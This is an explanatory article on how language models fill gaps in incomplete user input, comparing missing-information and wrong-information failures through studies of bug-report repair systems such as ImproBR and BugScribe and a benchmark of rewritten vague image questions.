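# Missing information and wrong information when language models complete incomplete user input

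## What it means to complete incomplete input

People seldom give a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, all the information needed to help them. They ask it to "make it better" without saying what would be better, or to "generate test cases" without specifying a format or scope. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists both as typical defects. These requests are examples of incomplete input, which is a description or request that lacks, or leaves ambiguous, information someone needs to act on it correctly. Each missing or ambiguous piece of that information is a gap.

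Some omissions leave no gap, such as not mentioning the laptop's colour when reporting a software fault. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools), classifies each removal by how agents then perform. A removal is outcome-critical if agents consistently fail without the information, and benign if losing it does no harm.

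When a user's input is missing details, a model can ask the user for them, which is called a clarification request. It can also leave a placeholder, a visible mark that a detail is unknown. The rules for rewriting vague questions in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) call for a bracketed note beginning "SPECIFY" wherever the missing context cannot be inferred with high confidence. Or the model can supply the details itself and return a fuller description, called a completion, or repair.

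Completions matter because other work builds on them. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) proposes a system in which a language model enhances each incoming bug report, and the later stages, from reproducing the bug to writing a fix, use the enhanced text alongside the original. A wrong detail added during enhancement can therefore affect every later stage.

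### The parts of a bug report

Bug reports, in which users and testers describe software faults to developers, are convenient for studying completion because a developer can follow a report and see whether the fault appears. Saha, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports*, name three essential parts: the observed behaviour (what the program did wrong), the expected behaviour (what it should have done), and the steps to reproduce (the actions that make the fault appear, ideally one tap or keystroke per step). In its *Bug Writing Guidelines* for people reporting Firefox faults, Mozilla also asks for the version and operating system, which are part of the environment in which the fault occurred. Mozilla gives "It doesn't work" as an example of a bad description and asks reporters to keep observations separate from speculation.

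Take an invented report from a user of a note-taking program: "Export is broken since the update. Worked on my old laptop."

The user reports an observed behaviour, but "broken" could mean a crash, an empty file or a button that does nothing. The expected behaviour is unstated but easy to guess, and there are no steps to reproduce the problem. "The update" may be an update of the program or of the operating system. The user mentions only the machine on which export worked, without saying whether it ever received the update. If it didn't, the update may be the cause, but if it did, the new machine is more likely to be. Mozilla's advice on filing bugs has separate questions about the hardware and about whether the feature worked in an earlier version, and the user's second sentence only partly answers them.

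*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people leave out important information largely because it is hard to collect, rather than because they are careless. The paper surveyed developers and reporters from the Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla projects about which items matter in a bug report. The two groups' rankings agreed closely, and both put steps to reproduce at the top. Yet what reporters supplied bore almost no relation to what developers found most important. These reporters had each filed at least 25 reports, whereas an ordinary user may not know what is needed.

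### Absent and ambiguous information

The export report leaves out the steps, whereas "the update" is ambiguous because it can be read in more than one way. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks built around this difference. One task asks for the number of lines in a file. Its ambiguous variant asks for a suitable summary of the file, which the agent could reasonably interpret in several ways. The variant with missing information identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce. The researchers made such variants for a task's goal, its context (which files, which sources) and its constraints (what the agent may not do), and ran 48 tasks with five models. Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguity did in all three areas.

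One reason to expect this is that one kind of gap is easier to notice than the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, point out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, so a careful reader can find them. Nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. A reader must already know that operating systems matter to notice that the export report doesn't mention one.

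The same researchers define missing information exactly. A problem has a set of variables, some with known values, constraints that link them, and a target whose value someone wants to know. The target is known if every combination of values that fits the constraints and the given facts leads to the same answer. If at least two answers remain possible, the problem is underspecified. Its degree, k, is the smallest number of variables whose values would settle the answer, whatever those values turn out to be. For example, a player in a guessing game who knows that the animal can swim, and has shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle left, needs three more traits (gills, eggs, feathers) to be sure of identifying it, so k is 3, even though a player who asks about gills first and hears yes needs only one question to identify the shark. For the export report, the target is whatever a developer must do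 to see the fault, and the variables include the program version, the operating system and the menu command. Real reports don't come with a finite list of variables, so outside such puzzles k is more a way of thinking than something one can count.

Absence and ambiguity also overlap more than the definitions suggest. One type of vague question in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is an expression that lacks a component a reader would expect, which makes several readings possible. The question in the title is a fair example, since it names no sport, country or year. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe a programming task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. This could mean the largest number of any kind or the largest whole number, so one can call the task ambiguous or say that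 a rule is absent. (The model they show chose the largest number every time, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.) The distinction is still worth keeping because a model has to look at the wording to find an ambiguity and at what the task requires to find an absence.

### Missing-information and wrong-information failures

A missing-information failure occurs because a needed detail is absent. For example, a developer opens the bug report about exporting, finds no steps and cannot reproduce the fault. If the report instead states a detail that is false for this user's case, the result is a wrong-information failure. The developer follows the listed steps on the listed machine, sees the export work and closes the report.

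Zimmermann and colleagues surveyed developers about problems with bug reports and received 130 usable responses. Incomplete information was by far the most common problem, and it tied with errors in the steps to reproduce as the most severe. One developer wrote, "The biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information." People wrote those reports without a model, so the wrong details were their own mistakes. Such mistakes were not rare (205 Eclipse reports were filed under Windows and later moved to Linux), but a person who does not know a menu path will usually leave it out. A model can fill one in anyway, so the survey's balance between missing and wrong information may not hold for reports that a model completes.

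Missing and false information also affect a model differently when it works from the text. According to Tian and colleagues, a model that lacks relevant context may fall back on general knowledge or guesswork, while a model that receives a false statement may accept it and produce a consistent but wrong answer. Missing information does not always stop a model from finishing a task, however. When Huang and colleagues blurred or removed the constraints in their AM-Bench tasks, the agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points.

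A model can leave one gap in a report open and fill another wrongly, so a single completed text can have both missing and wrong information. In an example from Saha and colleagues about the Android app Ultrasonic, models without data about the app correctly wrote that the user enters the server address. But they added steps for entering a username and password, which are not needed to trigger the fault, and left out a tap on "OK" and a swipe, which are. Errors also appeared with the researchers' own system, BugScribe, which uses data from the app. In its descriptions of behaviour, missing elements fell from 59 to 3 or fewer, while incorrect ones rose from none to between 9 and 19. Judging a completion therefore requires counting the errors it adds as well as the gaps it closes.

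### Where a supplied detail comes from

A model that fills a gap in a user's input must get the missing detail from somewhere. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*: assertions by the user, assertions in documents, and the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its parameters.

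In the export report, the user's words support the claim that the fault began with an update. The model may supply a menu path from parametric knowledge, because its training data included many descriptions of the program. It may take a setting from a retrieved document, such as a help page. *Agents in the Sandbox* (2025) describes a retrieval system for reproducing Minecraft crashes, which matches each bug report to pages of a Minecraft wiki before it writes the steps. BugScribe uses a recorded map of the app's own screens and the taps that connect them. That map counts here as a document, since a person can look the detail up in it.

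The source matters because any of the three can be wrong, and models do not reliably detect the error. Li and colleagues gave 27 models multiple-choice questions together with a statement from a user, a document or both. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. When a model answered correctly unaided and was then given a single wrong assertion, it kept its answer only 31 to 41% of the time on average. The models were from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and the questions covered common sense and school arithmetic, so this is indirect evidence about bug reports and about newer models.

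Knowing where a detail came from does not settle whether anything supports it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models for the capital of France after showing them a short document. The models answered "Paris" whether the document gave the capital or described snow on the hills. In the snow case, the models attributed the answer to their own knowledge when asked. The researchers then replaced the snow document with one that stated the answer, after the model had replied but before they asked about its source, and the attribution never changed. A true and well-documented detail can therefore come from training. Support is more useful than origin to a developer who has to rely on a completion, because it can be checked from outside the model. A grounded detail is one that a reader can trace to the user's text or to an identified source that supports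 it.

### Unsupported details and false details

An ungrounded detail may still be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of unfounded content in model output, separates contradictions of the source from additions that can't be verified from it, and notes that the additions are often accurate.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the difference formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. A reference text can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. Under their faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under their factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue. Both criteria pass a plain correct answer, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail. If a correct answer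 includes a true detail that the reference does not mention, it fails only the faithfulness criterion.

That disagreement can have a large effect on a measurement. A human annotator judged 300 answers by the model Mistral-7B and accepted 147 as factually correct. GPT-5.4, with instructions modeled on the faithfulness criterion, flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinated. With instructions that spelled out factual correctness, it flagged only 40 of them, but it also missed 17 bad answers that it had caught under the first instructions. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less between the two sets of instructions, so the size of the effect depends on the judge.

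Language models guess missing information correctly often enough to matter. Huang and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model medical multiple-choice cases with only the opening information about each patient and did not let it ask questions. It answered 58 to 69% correctly, compared with 86 to 91% when it had the full record. Deleting every unsupported detail would therefore discard many correct guesses, while keeping every plausible one would also keep wrong guesses.

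Unlike the answer to a trivia question such as the capital of France, the correct details in a bug report can depend on which version of the product the user has installed. For example, a menu command may move between versions, so a location that is right for one version can be wrong for the user's. Even a detail supported by a document can be wrong, because the document may be out of date.

### The export report, completed

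Suppose a model turns the user's two sentences into this:

> Observed behaviour: Since the latest update, exporting a note on the user's old laptop produces no file.
>
> Expected behaviour: The program saves the exported note as a file.
>
> Steps to reproduce: 1. Open a note. 2. In Settings, switch on "Background export". 3. Choose File, then Export.
>
> Environment: Old laptop, latest version of the program.

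The user has in fact moved to a new laptop, and export fails there. The laptop runs version 6 of the program, where Export is in the Share menu rather than the File menu, where version 5 had it. The "Background export" step comes from a help page that the program's maker has since replaced with one telling users to leave the setting off. The user did get no file, although no one could have known that from the original message.

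| Detail in the completed report | Where it came from | Support | True for this user? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault began with an update | User's words | User's text | Yes | None |
| Export produces no file | Model's guess from training | None | Yes | None |
| Export is in the File menu | Training | None | No | Version drift |
| The old laptop is the failing machine | User's words, misread | None; the text points the other way | No | Misread context |
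| "Background export" must be on | Retrieved help page | The old help page | No | Stale source |

Version drift means that a supplied detail is true of a different version of the product from the one the user has. Misread context means that a detail is based on a misreading of what the user wrote or showed. A stale source is a retrieved document that was once correct but is now out of date. The completed report is also missing information, since it still doesn't give a developer the version number or operating system.

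Version drift and a stale source can occur together, as when an old help page describes an old version. In the export report they are separate. The File menu path is a case of version drift, since it still works for users still on version 5, while the advice about "Background export" comes from a stale source and is now wrong for users of both versions.

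## What happened when models repaired bug reports

Several research groups have had language models repair real bug reports and measured how much the reports improved. ImproBR, which Akyol, Dedeler and Tüzün presented in 2026, repairs reports from Mojira, the public bug tracker for the game Minecraft. It is the most instructive case because its developers measured everything from a report's layout to whether someone could use it to reproduce the bug. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era*, which shares an author with ImproBR, summarises the method and results.

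### How ImproBR repairs a report

ImproBR first checks whether a bug report's steps to reproduce, observed behaviour or expected behaviour are missing or of poor quality. It does this with rules of thumb and DistilBERT, a small language model that the developers trained to classify the text of reports.

The system then retrieves material from the Minecraft Wiki and passes it to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model writes the missing sections and rewrites the weak ones. The developers added the wiki to keep the model accurate about the game and to limit how much it makes up.

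In an invented example, a player reports only "My boat vanished when I logged back in." The classifier should find an observed behaviour and no steps. The wiki describes how to build a boat and get into it, so the model can base those steps on the wiki. But the wiki doesn't record whether this player was on a shared server or was still sitting in the boat when logging out. If the fault depends on either detail, the model must guess it or leave it out.

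The developers compared the original and repaired reports on six measures. The last two rows of the table come from a manual evaluation of 139 reports, which the summary describes as challenging.

| Measure | Original | Repaired | Would a false detail lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural completeness (average) | 7.9% | 96.4% | No |
| Words in the steps section (average) | 9.1 | 111.9 | No |
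| Minecraft terms per report (average) | 0.36 | 4.59 | No |
| Similarity of the steps to those in another report of the same fault | 0.020 | 0.180 | Perhaps slightly |
| Steps that someone can carry out | 28.8% | 67.6% | Only if it makes a step impossible |
| Fully reproducible reports | 1 of 139 | 13 of 139 | Yes, if it keeps the fault from appearing |

### Why so few repaired reports were reproducible

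Of the 139 reports, 28.8% is 40 and 67.6% is 94. After repair, 94 reports had steps that someone could carry out, but only 13 were fully reproducible. At least 81 therefore had usable steps but were not fully reproducible.

Structural completeness depends on whether a report's sections are present, and ImproBR writes any section it finds missing, so the score was almost certain to rise. The score of 96.4% shows that the system added missing sections reliably, but it doesn't measure whether what the model wrote in them is correct.

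Steps that someone can follow are a better sign, but a developer may follow them all without seeing the bug, as could happen with the completed export report.

Full reproduction is also harder because every necessary detail has to be right, so a mostly correct report can still fail. Suppose a fault takes twelve steps to reproduce, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all twelve steps are right in only 0.9^12, or about 28%, of reports. The share of reports that reproduce the fault could be well above that, because errors may cluster in a few bad reports and a person following the steps can often fill in an obvious omission.

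Some of the 139 faults may have been impossible to reproduce from any report. The summary doesn't give the number that could have been reproduced from a correct, expert-written report, so it's unclear how far 13 is from the best possible result. *Agents in the Sandbox* avoided this uncertainty by testing its crash-reproducing system, BugCraft, on 86 Minecraft crash reports known to be reproducible. It used each report as the player first submitted it, before moderators or staff of Mojang, the game's developer, had changed it. An edited report may already contain the details that a repair system is supposed to supply. BugCraft's agent had to crash the game itself, and *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* gives its success rate as 34.9%. That isn't directly comparable with ImproBR's 13 of 139, because the ImproBR figure comes from a manual evaluation and BugCraft's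 test set contained only crashes.

The summary gives no breakdown by cause for the 126 reports that ImproBR didn't make fully reproducible. Version drift, misread context, stale wiki pages and a simple lack of information could each explain some of them, but these results don't favor any one explanation. GPT-4o mini is also a weak model by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might do better with the same wiki pages, but it would still lack any information that only the player had.

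### Scores that ignore false details

Two of ImproBR's measures increase when a model writes more, even if the added text is wrong. The steps sections became about twelve times longer, and the number of Minecraft terms per report rose by nearly the same factor, so the added terms may only reflect the added length. Both scores would rise, for example, if a model added a step that sent the developer to the wrong menu.

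In *Can We Enhance Bug Report Quality Using LLMs?*, Acharya and Ginde (2025) had models turn loosely written bug reports into structured ones with separate sections for steps, expected results and actual results. They scored the reports with CTQRS, a set of 13 rules for assessing a report's quality from its grammar and wording. Rules of this kind don't involve running the program, so a well-formed false statement can score as highly as a true one.

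One sample output, from a version of Mistral 7B trained for the task, has a problem that such a score can miss. The report describes a browser whose print preview ignores the page scale. Its steps go through an accessibility setting and a three-dot menu, as in a fairly modern browser, but the software version is a Mozilla build dated April 2002 for OS/2, an old desktop operating system. The steps and the version can hardly belong to the same program. The model may have copied the version from its input or produced it unprompted, but either way a developer who trusted it would test the wrong software. The report is still well structured, since it has every section, and the version number makes it look more precise.

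In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), three people independently labelled each part of a set of model-written summaries as supported by the source, incomplete or fabricated. Over 60% of the parts were incomplete or fabricated, so the share that was fabricated is lower.

### Checking repairs against the app

Saha and colleagues evaluated BugScribe against correct answers. For each of 48 reports from 26 Android apps, one researcher read the report, watched a video of the fault, and wrote down a minimal sequence of actions that reproduces the fault. A second researcher checked the sequence. The 48 sequences contain 599 steps.

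The team then compared each report with its sequence. They marked steps that matched the sequence as correct, required steps that weren't in the report as missing, and steps that the fault didn't require as extra. They graded the descriptions of observed and expected behaviour in a similar way, with separate labels for missing and incorrect elements, which let them catch the errors that BugScribe added to those descriptions.

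BugScribe uses its map of the app to write the steps. It first ranks the app's screens by how likely the fault is to occur on each. It then gives the model all the recorded taps and other actions, and the model looks for a route that fits the user's report and ends at the top-ranked screen. After writing the steps, BugScribe uses them and the screens they pass through to write the observed and expected behaviour.

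The original reports contained 193 of the 599 required steps, plus 4 extra ones. With GPT-5.4 as its model, BugScribe raised the number of correct steps to 532 and the number of extra ones to 57. GPT-5.4 alone, with nearly the same instructions but no data from the app, produced 345 correct steps and 183 extra ones, so compared with the original reports it added more unnecessary steps (179) than correct ones (152). Without that data, the model could evidently write plausible steps, but they were often not the ones the app required.

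The number of extra steps probably overstates the number of false ones. Apps often have several routes to the same screen, and a step on a different but valid route can count as extra. A harmless tap on a real button also counts the same as a tap on a button that doesn't exist. But the grading can miss errors too, because it leaves out the environment. BugScribe copies the device and Android version from the user's report, so if the user got them wrong, the repaired report repeats the error and its score doesn't change.

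The researchers also tested whether the repaired reports were useful. They had Mobilerun, an AI agent that operates Android apps through the screen, try to reproduce 40 of the faults three times with each version of the report. It succeeded in 43.3% of attempts with the original reports, 68.3% with BugScribe's, and 70.8% with the researchers' own correct reports. BugScribe's reports were nearly as useful to the agent as the correct ones.

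The team also tested Acharya and Ginde's method, which they had updated to use GPT-5.4. Its reports led to reproduction in 44.2% of attempts, hardly more than the original reports. A clear structure helped very little here when necessary steps were still missing. GPT-5.4 without app data did better, at 53.3%, despite its many extra steps. In this test, missing steps seem to have done more harm than unnecessary ones.

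A user's report on the flashcard app AnkiDroid said to enter a word in the advanced editor and press "TRANSLATE", but didn't explain how to open the editor or mention that the Glosbe dictionary has to be selected. When given the original report or a version written without app data, the agent searched for the editor in unrelated places such as the settings. BugScribe's version included the whole route. In another app, Tricky Tripper, the crash occurs only if the user has already added a traveller to the trip, and only BugScribe's report included that condition.

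A successful reproduction doesn't prove that every detail in the report is right. The researchers let the agent take extra actions when it needed them to carry out a step, so it could sometimes get past an omission or a vague instruction. When a reproduction fails, identifying the wrong detail requires comparing the report with the correct steps.

Saha and colleagues name three main causes of wrong or incomplete steps in BugScribe's output: the app offered several possible routes, the user's report was very poor, or BugScribe had picked the wrong screen as the site of the fault. For example, a report on the photo app Phimp.me contained only one vague step about trying different images. Of the 13 required steps, BugScribe found only 6 with GPT-5.4 and 8 with Claude Opus 4.6. BugScribe also made mistakes when describing the app's behaviour. In a report on the browser Firefox Focus, the user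 mentioned repeatedly moving the cursor and tapping the status bar as a way around the fault, and BugScribe treated this workaround as the trigger. The researchers illustrate these causes with examples but don't say how many errors each one accounts for.

BugScribe's results look far better than ImproBR's, but the difference can't all be attributed to the map of the app. BugScribe used much newer models, its test reports came with videos of the fault, and the researchers left out eight faults that their setup couldn't reproduce. The fairer comparison is within the BugScribe study, where GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with app data and 53.3% without it. That advantage depends on someone having explored the relevant part of the app, because if the map lacks the faulty feature, BugScribe has to rely on the user's report alone.

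### Repairs that draw on source code

A model can also work from the program's source code. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) used 492 crash reports from eight large Java systems. Each report contained a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, but many contained little else. Only 58 gave steps to reproduce the crash, and 103 suggested a fix.

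The researchers tried two ways of adding the missing information. In the simpler one, a model received the report and the code of the functions in the stack trace, and wrote the enhanced report in one step. In the other, an agent could also follow the connections from those functions to the rest of the code to gather evidence. Both produced a report with the root cause, steps to reproduce, the location of the problem, advice on repairing it and a possible fix.

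The researchers compared the location in each enhanced report with the one in the developers' own fix. A text-search method working from the original reports put the right function first in 10.6% of cases. The right function came first in 40.2% to 43.1% of the enhanced reports, or about 198 to 212 of the 492. This comparison can reveal a wrong detail, which a score for structure cannot. A developer who went straight to the first suggestion in an enhanced report would still have started in the wrong place more than half the time.

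The evidence for the other added details is weaker. The researchers compared the suggested fixes with the developers' actual changes, and the fixes scored about 56 to 57% on a standard measure of code similarity, but code can resemble a working fix and still fail. They also inspected a sample of reports by hand for the clarity of the location, the completeness of the root cause and the usefulness of the repair advice. Neither check covered the steps to reproduce, which the models had to supply for the 434 original reports that lacked them. In a separate study, 16 participants rated the enhanced reports 4.59 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.0 for the originals. People may well find a clear explanation helpful before they discover that it's wrong, so these ratings don't show whether the added details were accurate.

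Source code can't fill every gap in a bug report. Al Fahim and colleagues describe a report from the Apache ZooKeeper project that contained only a stack trace and one sentence nearly identical to the title. A developer had to ask the reporter for the server configuration, and the problem took about eight months to resolve. A model with access to the code might have worked out which settings could cause the crash, but it could not have determined from the code which ones the reporter's server was using.

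### Which missing parts matter to an agent

So far the aim has mostly been to give a report the parts that human developers want, but the reader is increasingly an AI agent that tries to fix the fault itself. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts such agents need. The study first looked at how 87 repair agents had performed on 433 reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Agents were more likely to succeed when the report included a suggested fix, a script that reproduces the fault, the project's source code or an indication of where the problem was. They were less likely to succeed with longer reports.

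These correlations may partly reflect the faults themselves. For example, a difficult fault may need a long description, and a reporter who can suggest a fix has probably found an easy fault. The researchers therefore also ran controlled tests, giving two models the same tasks with different parts of the report removed or rearranged. Both models did worse when clues to the fault's location were removed, and also when the expected behaviour was removed.

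A model can often supply the expected behaviour safely. Saha and colleagues found that BugScribe's app data made little difference to this part, since one can usually infer what the program should have done from what went wrong. Adding the location seems much riskier, since it was often wrong in the enhanced crash reports.

Steps to reproduce, which developers ranked first in the survey by Zimmermann and colleagues, mattered much less to the repair agents. Steps in ordinary prose contributed little and in some cases were associated with lower success. The agents' different jobs can explain the apparent conflict with the BugScribe results. Mobilerun could reach a fault only by tapping through the app, so it needed every step, whereas a repair agent can read the code and go directly to the faulty part. Making a report's steps twelve times longer, as ImproBR did, could help an agent like Mobilerun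 but give a repair agent more text to read.

When Khatib and colleagues flattened lists or removed section headings, agents solved fewer tasks, although all the content was still there. ImproBR's sections might therefore help a repair agent even where they add no new facts.

The two models also responded differently to missing information. Qwen searched more widely and sometimes ran out of its allotted turns, while Gemma settled early on a plausible interpretation and based its fix on it. An agent like Gemma can therefore act on a guess even when nobody has added one to the report. The experiments removed and rearranged information but did not add false details, so they measure how much missing information harms repair but not whether a wrong detail would do more harm.

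## How to count gaps closed and errors added

The number of reproducible reports rose from 1 before ImproBR's repair to 13 after, but these totals don't show what happened to each report. An evaluator has to record each case's outcome before and after repair to learn whether repair replaces missing-information failures with wrong-information ones.

### Following each report through repair

Suppose a team tests repair on 100 bug reports (the numbers are invented). One developer tries to reproduce each fault from the original report. A second developer, who hasn't seen the original, tries from the repaired report. For each attempt, they record either a success or the main cause of failure. The category "Other" covers causes outside the report, such as a fault that needs hardware the team doesn't own.

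| Outcome with the original | Reports | Success after repair | Missing information after repair | Wrong information after repair | Other failure after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing information | 64 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong information | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other failure | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 20 | 18 | 12 |

Repair raised successes from 20 to 50 and wrong-information failures from 4 to 18. Of the 64 reports that had failed for missing information, repair fixed 32 and left 20 still lacking something. In the other 12, it replaced the missing detail with a false one. It also caused 2 reports that had worked to fail.

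Shares of failures are misleading without the counts. The share of "other" failures rises from 15% (12 of 80) to 24% (12 of 50) only because there are fewer failures overall; the same 12 reports failed for the same reasons. The share due to wrong information rises about sevenfold, from 5% to 36%, while the number of such failures grows four and a half times, from 4 to 18.

Before-and-after totals can mislead too. Suppose repair had fixed 44 of the 64 reports, left the other 20 unchanged, and broken 14 of the 20 that had worked. The totals would match those in the table, but no missing-information failure would have turned into a wrong-information one. The team would also need a different remedy, because leaving working reports alone would prevent all 14 new errors, compared with only 2 in the table.

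A case can move from missing to wrong information without the model adding an error. For example, a user's bug report may name the wrong menu and also leave out the steps to reproduce the bug. A developer working from the original report gives up because the steps are missing. After the model fills in the steps, the developer gets far enough to be misled by the wrong menu. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the false detail was already in the user's text.

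Some outcomes also change by chance, especially when a model does the task. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-8B answer the same mathematics problems twice. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the two answers disagreed about 45% of the time. Testing the original reports twice would show how many outcomes change without any repair.

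### What a wrong detail may cost

Whether the repair in the table was worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong-information failure is than a missing-information one. Let *m* be the average cost of a missing-information failure and *w* the average cost of a wrong-information failure. The original reports cost 64*m* + 4*w* and the repaired ones cost 20*m* + 18*w*. The 12 other failures cost the same either way and cancel out. Repair pays if

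20*m* + 18*w* < 64*m* + 4*w*,

which simplifies to 14*w* < 44*m*, or *w*/*m* < 44/14, about 3.1.

For example, if a developer loses 10 minutes on a report with missing steps before writing back to the user, repair saves time overall as long as a false detail wastes less than about 31 minutes on average. A developer who follows a wrong menu path may lose only a few minutes before finding that the menu doesn't exist, but one who tests the wrong laptop and closes a real bug may set the project back by far more than half an hour.

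The threshold is sensitive to errors the evaluator overlooks. If 5 of the 32 apparent fixes turn out to contain a false detail that defeats the report's purpose, wrong-information failures rise by 19 instead of 14, and the threshold drops from 3.1 to 2.3. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to run the repair and check its output.

### Vague questions about pictures

*What Users Leave Unsaid* compared real users' questions before and after rewriting. Its benchmark, HAERAE-Vision (January 2026), contains 653 questions that people posted with images on Korean websites, each paired with a rewrite that fills in what the user left out. One user asks, "How do I remove this?", about something left on the ceiling after taking down a hook. In the rewrite, the question is how to remove the metal fitting left by a white ceiling hook hanger. Another user asks if there are more than "those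 3 baby dragons", and the rewrite includes the names of the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest in which the dragons appear.

The researchers started with 86,052 question-image pairs. The questions they discarded included those that three strong models already answered well and those that a model could answer equally well without the image. The remaining questions are therefore harder than a typical user's, and the gains from rewriting them may not carry over to easier ones.

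GPT-5.1 wrote the new versions with access to web search. Its instructions were to preserve the scope of the question, replace words such as "this" and "here" with what they refer to, and include only the visual details the question needs. It could search for proper names that the material strongly implied, but not for new steps, conditions or quantities. Where critical context remained uncertain, it had to leave a "SPECIFY" placeholder instead of guessing.

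In the invented example, a rule like this would have put a placeholder in place of each false detail in the 12 reports that went from missing to wrong information. Those reports would have remained missing-information failures, and the wrong-information total would have been 6 instead of 18. But the rule would also prevent some correct guesses, so some of the 32 fixes would be lost. The HAERAE-Vision results don't separate questions with placeholders from the rest, so they can't show how large that loss is.

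Three people then reviewed all 653 rewritten questions against the images. They corrected invented details, removed terms that were too specific and added context that was still missing.

The researchers scored the models' answers against a checklist of one to five requirements for each question. GPT-5-Mini, acting as judge, gave 1 point for each requirement the answer met, half a point for each it partly met, and 0 for each it missed. A model's score is its average over all questions.

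All six models that answered both versions scored 7.8 to 21.7 points higher on the rewritten questions. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest OpenAI model, gained the most, rising from 21.2 to 43.0. GPT-5 rose from 48.0 to 57.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.5 to 56.7. The researchers suggest that smaller models are worse at inferring unstated context from an image, so they benefit more from having it stated.

In a pilot with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, four models gained only 3.2 to 6.6 points. Average scores rose by 14.4 points on 11 coding questions but fell by 3.3 on 12 questions about household matters and machinery. With so few questions, that fall could easily be chance.

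### Searching from a vague question

The researchers tested two models to see whether searching the web for what the user left out could be an alternative to rewriting.

| Average score | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Original question with search | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Rewritten question | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Rewritten question with search | 59.7 | 56.7 |

Search helped with the original questions, but both models scored about two points higher with a rewritten question and no search. A question such as "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for until the model works out from the image what "this" is. The researchers saw models search on the user's words without making proper use of the image.

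The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of clear questions from the effect of search, because search helped produce the rewritten questions. GPT-5.1 could look up names while writing them, and the reviewers searched again to correct its mistakes. The scores show that a clear question helps more than searching from a vague one, but not that a model could have written equally good questions without search.

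### Unmasked errors

The researchers also examined how the kinds of error changed. They counted any answer with less than full marks as an error, which gave 3,164 errors on the original questions and 2,834 on the rewritten ones across the six models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned one to three categories to each error. The counts below are the published shares multiplied by these totals, rounded to the nearest ten.

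| Kind of error in the model's answer | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of explicitness | 84.3% | 69.7% | 2,670 | 1,980 |
| Failure to carry out a procedure | 66.6% | 64.3% | 2,110 | 1,820 |
| Misidentified object | 20.6% | 18.5% | 650 | 520 |
| Misunderstood Korean concept | 13.1% | 22.5% | 410 | 640 |
| Visual-text grounding | 5.2% | 16.6% | 160 | 470 |

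"Lack of explicitness" refers to the model's answer, not the user's question, and means that the answer omits facts the checklist requires. A visual-text grounding error means that the answer refers to the wrong part of the image for the question. The number of procedural errors fell by nearly 300, but their share hardly changed.

The researchers reject the idea that rewriting trades vague answers for misread images, though it seems to on these figures. They followed each combination of question and model from the original question to the rewritten one. They traced 461 grounding errors on the rewritten questions, all of which had been errors on the original questions too. Of these, 60 had already been grounding errors, and the other 401 (87%) had been in other categories, most often lack of explicitness. Rewriting also resolved 104 of the original grounding errors.

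When a question is vague, the model gives a vague answer, which fails before the model has made a claim about any particular part of the picture. Making the question specific forces the model to look at the relevant part, which exposes its inability to read it. This effect is called unmasking. In one case, a model gave a noncommittal answer about a written character and left out the details the checklist required. Asked the rewritten question, it attempted a specific answer and mistook the character 惹 for 心.

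This is good evidence that rewriting seldom turned a fully correct answer into a misreading of the image. It may have done so occasionally, since the published share of 16.6% implies about 470 grounding errors, about nine more than the 461 the researchers traced. They don't explain the difference. They also count an answer as an error whether it met three of four requirements or none, so an answer could become much worse without changing from correct to incorrect. The average scores rose, so this can't have been the usual pattern.

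Unmasking also doesn't make the new errors harmless. A user who gets a vague answer will probably ask again, while one who gets a specific misreading may act on it. In a calculation like the one above, the misreading still counts as a wrong answer. Knowing that it was unmasked mainly helps the developer choose a fix, which is to improve how the model reads images. The rewriting doesn't need to be more cautious.

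Misunderstandings of Korean concepts rose from about 410 to 640. The researchers published no similar tracking for these errors, but they attribute the rise to gaps in the models' knowledge that became visible once the questions were clear. For example, models mistook orange sandbags, kept beside a country road for winter snow, for safety markers or wasp traps.

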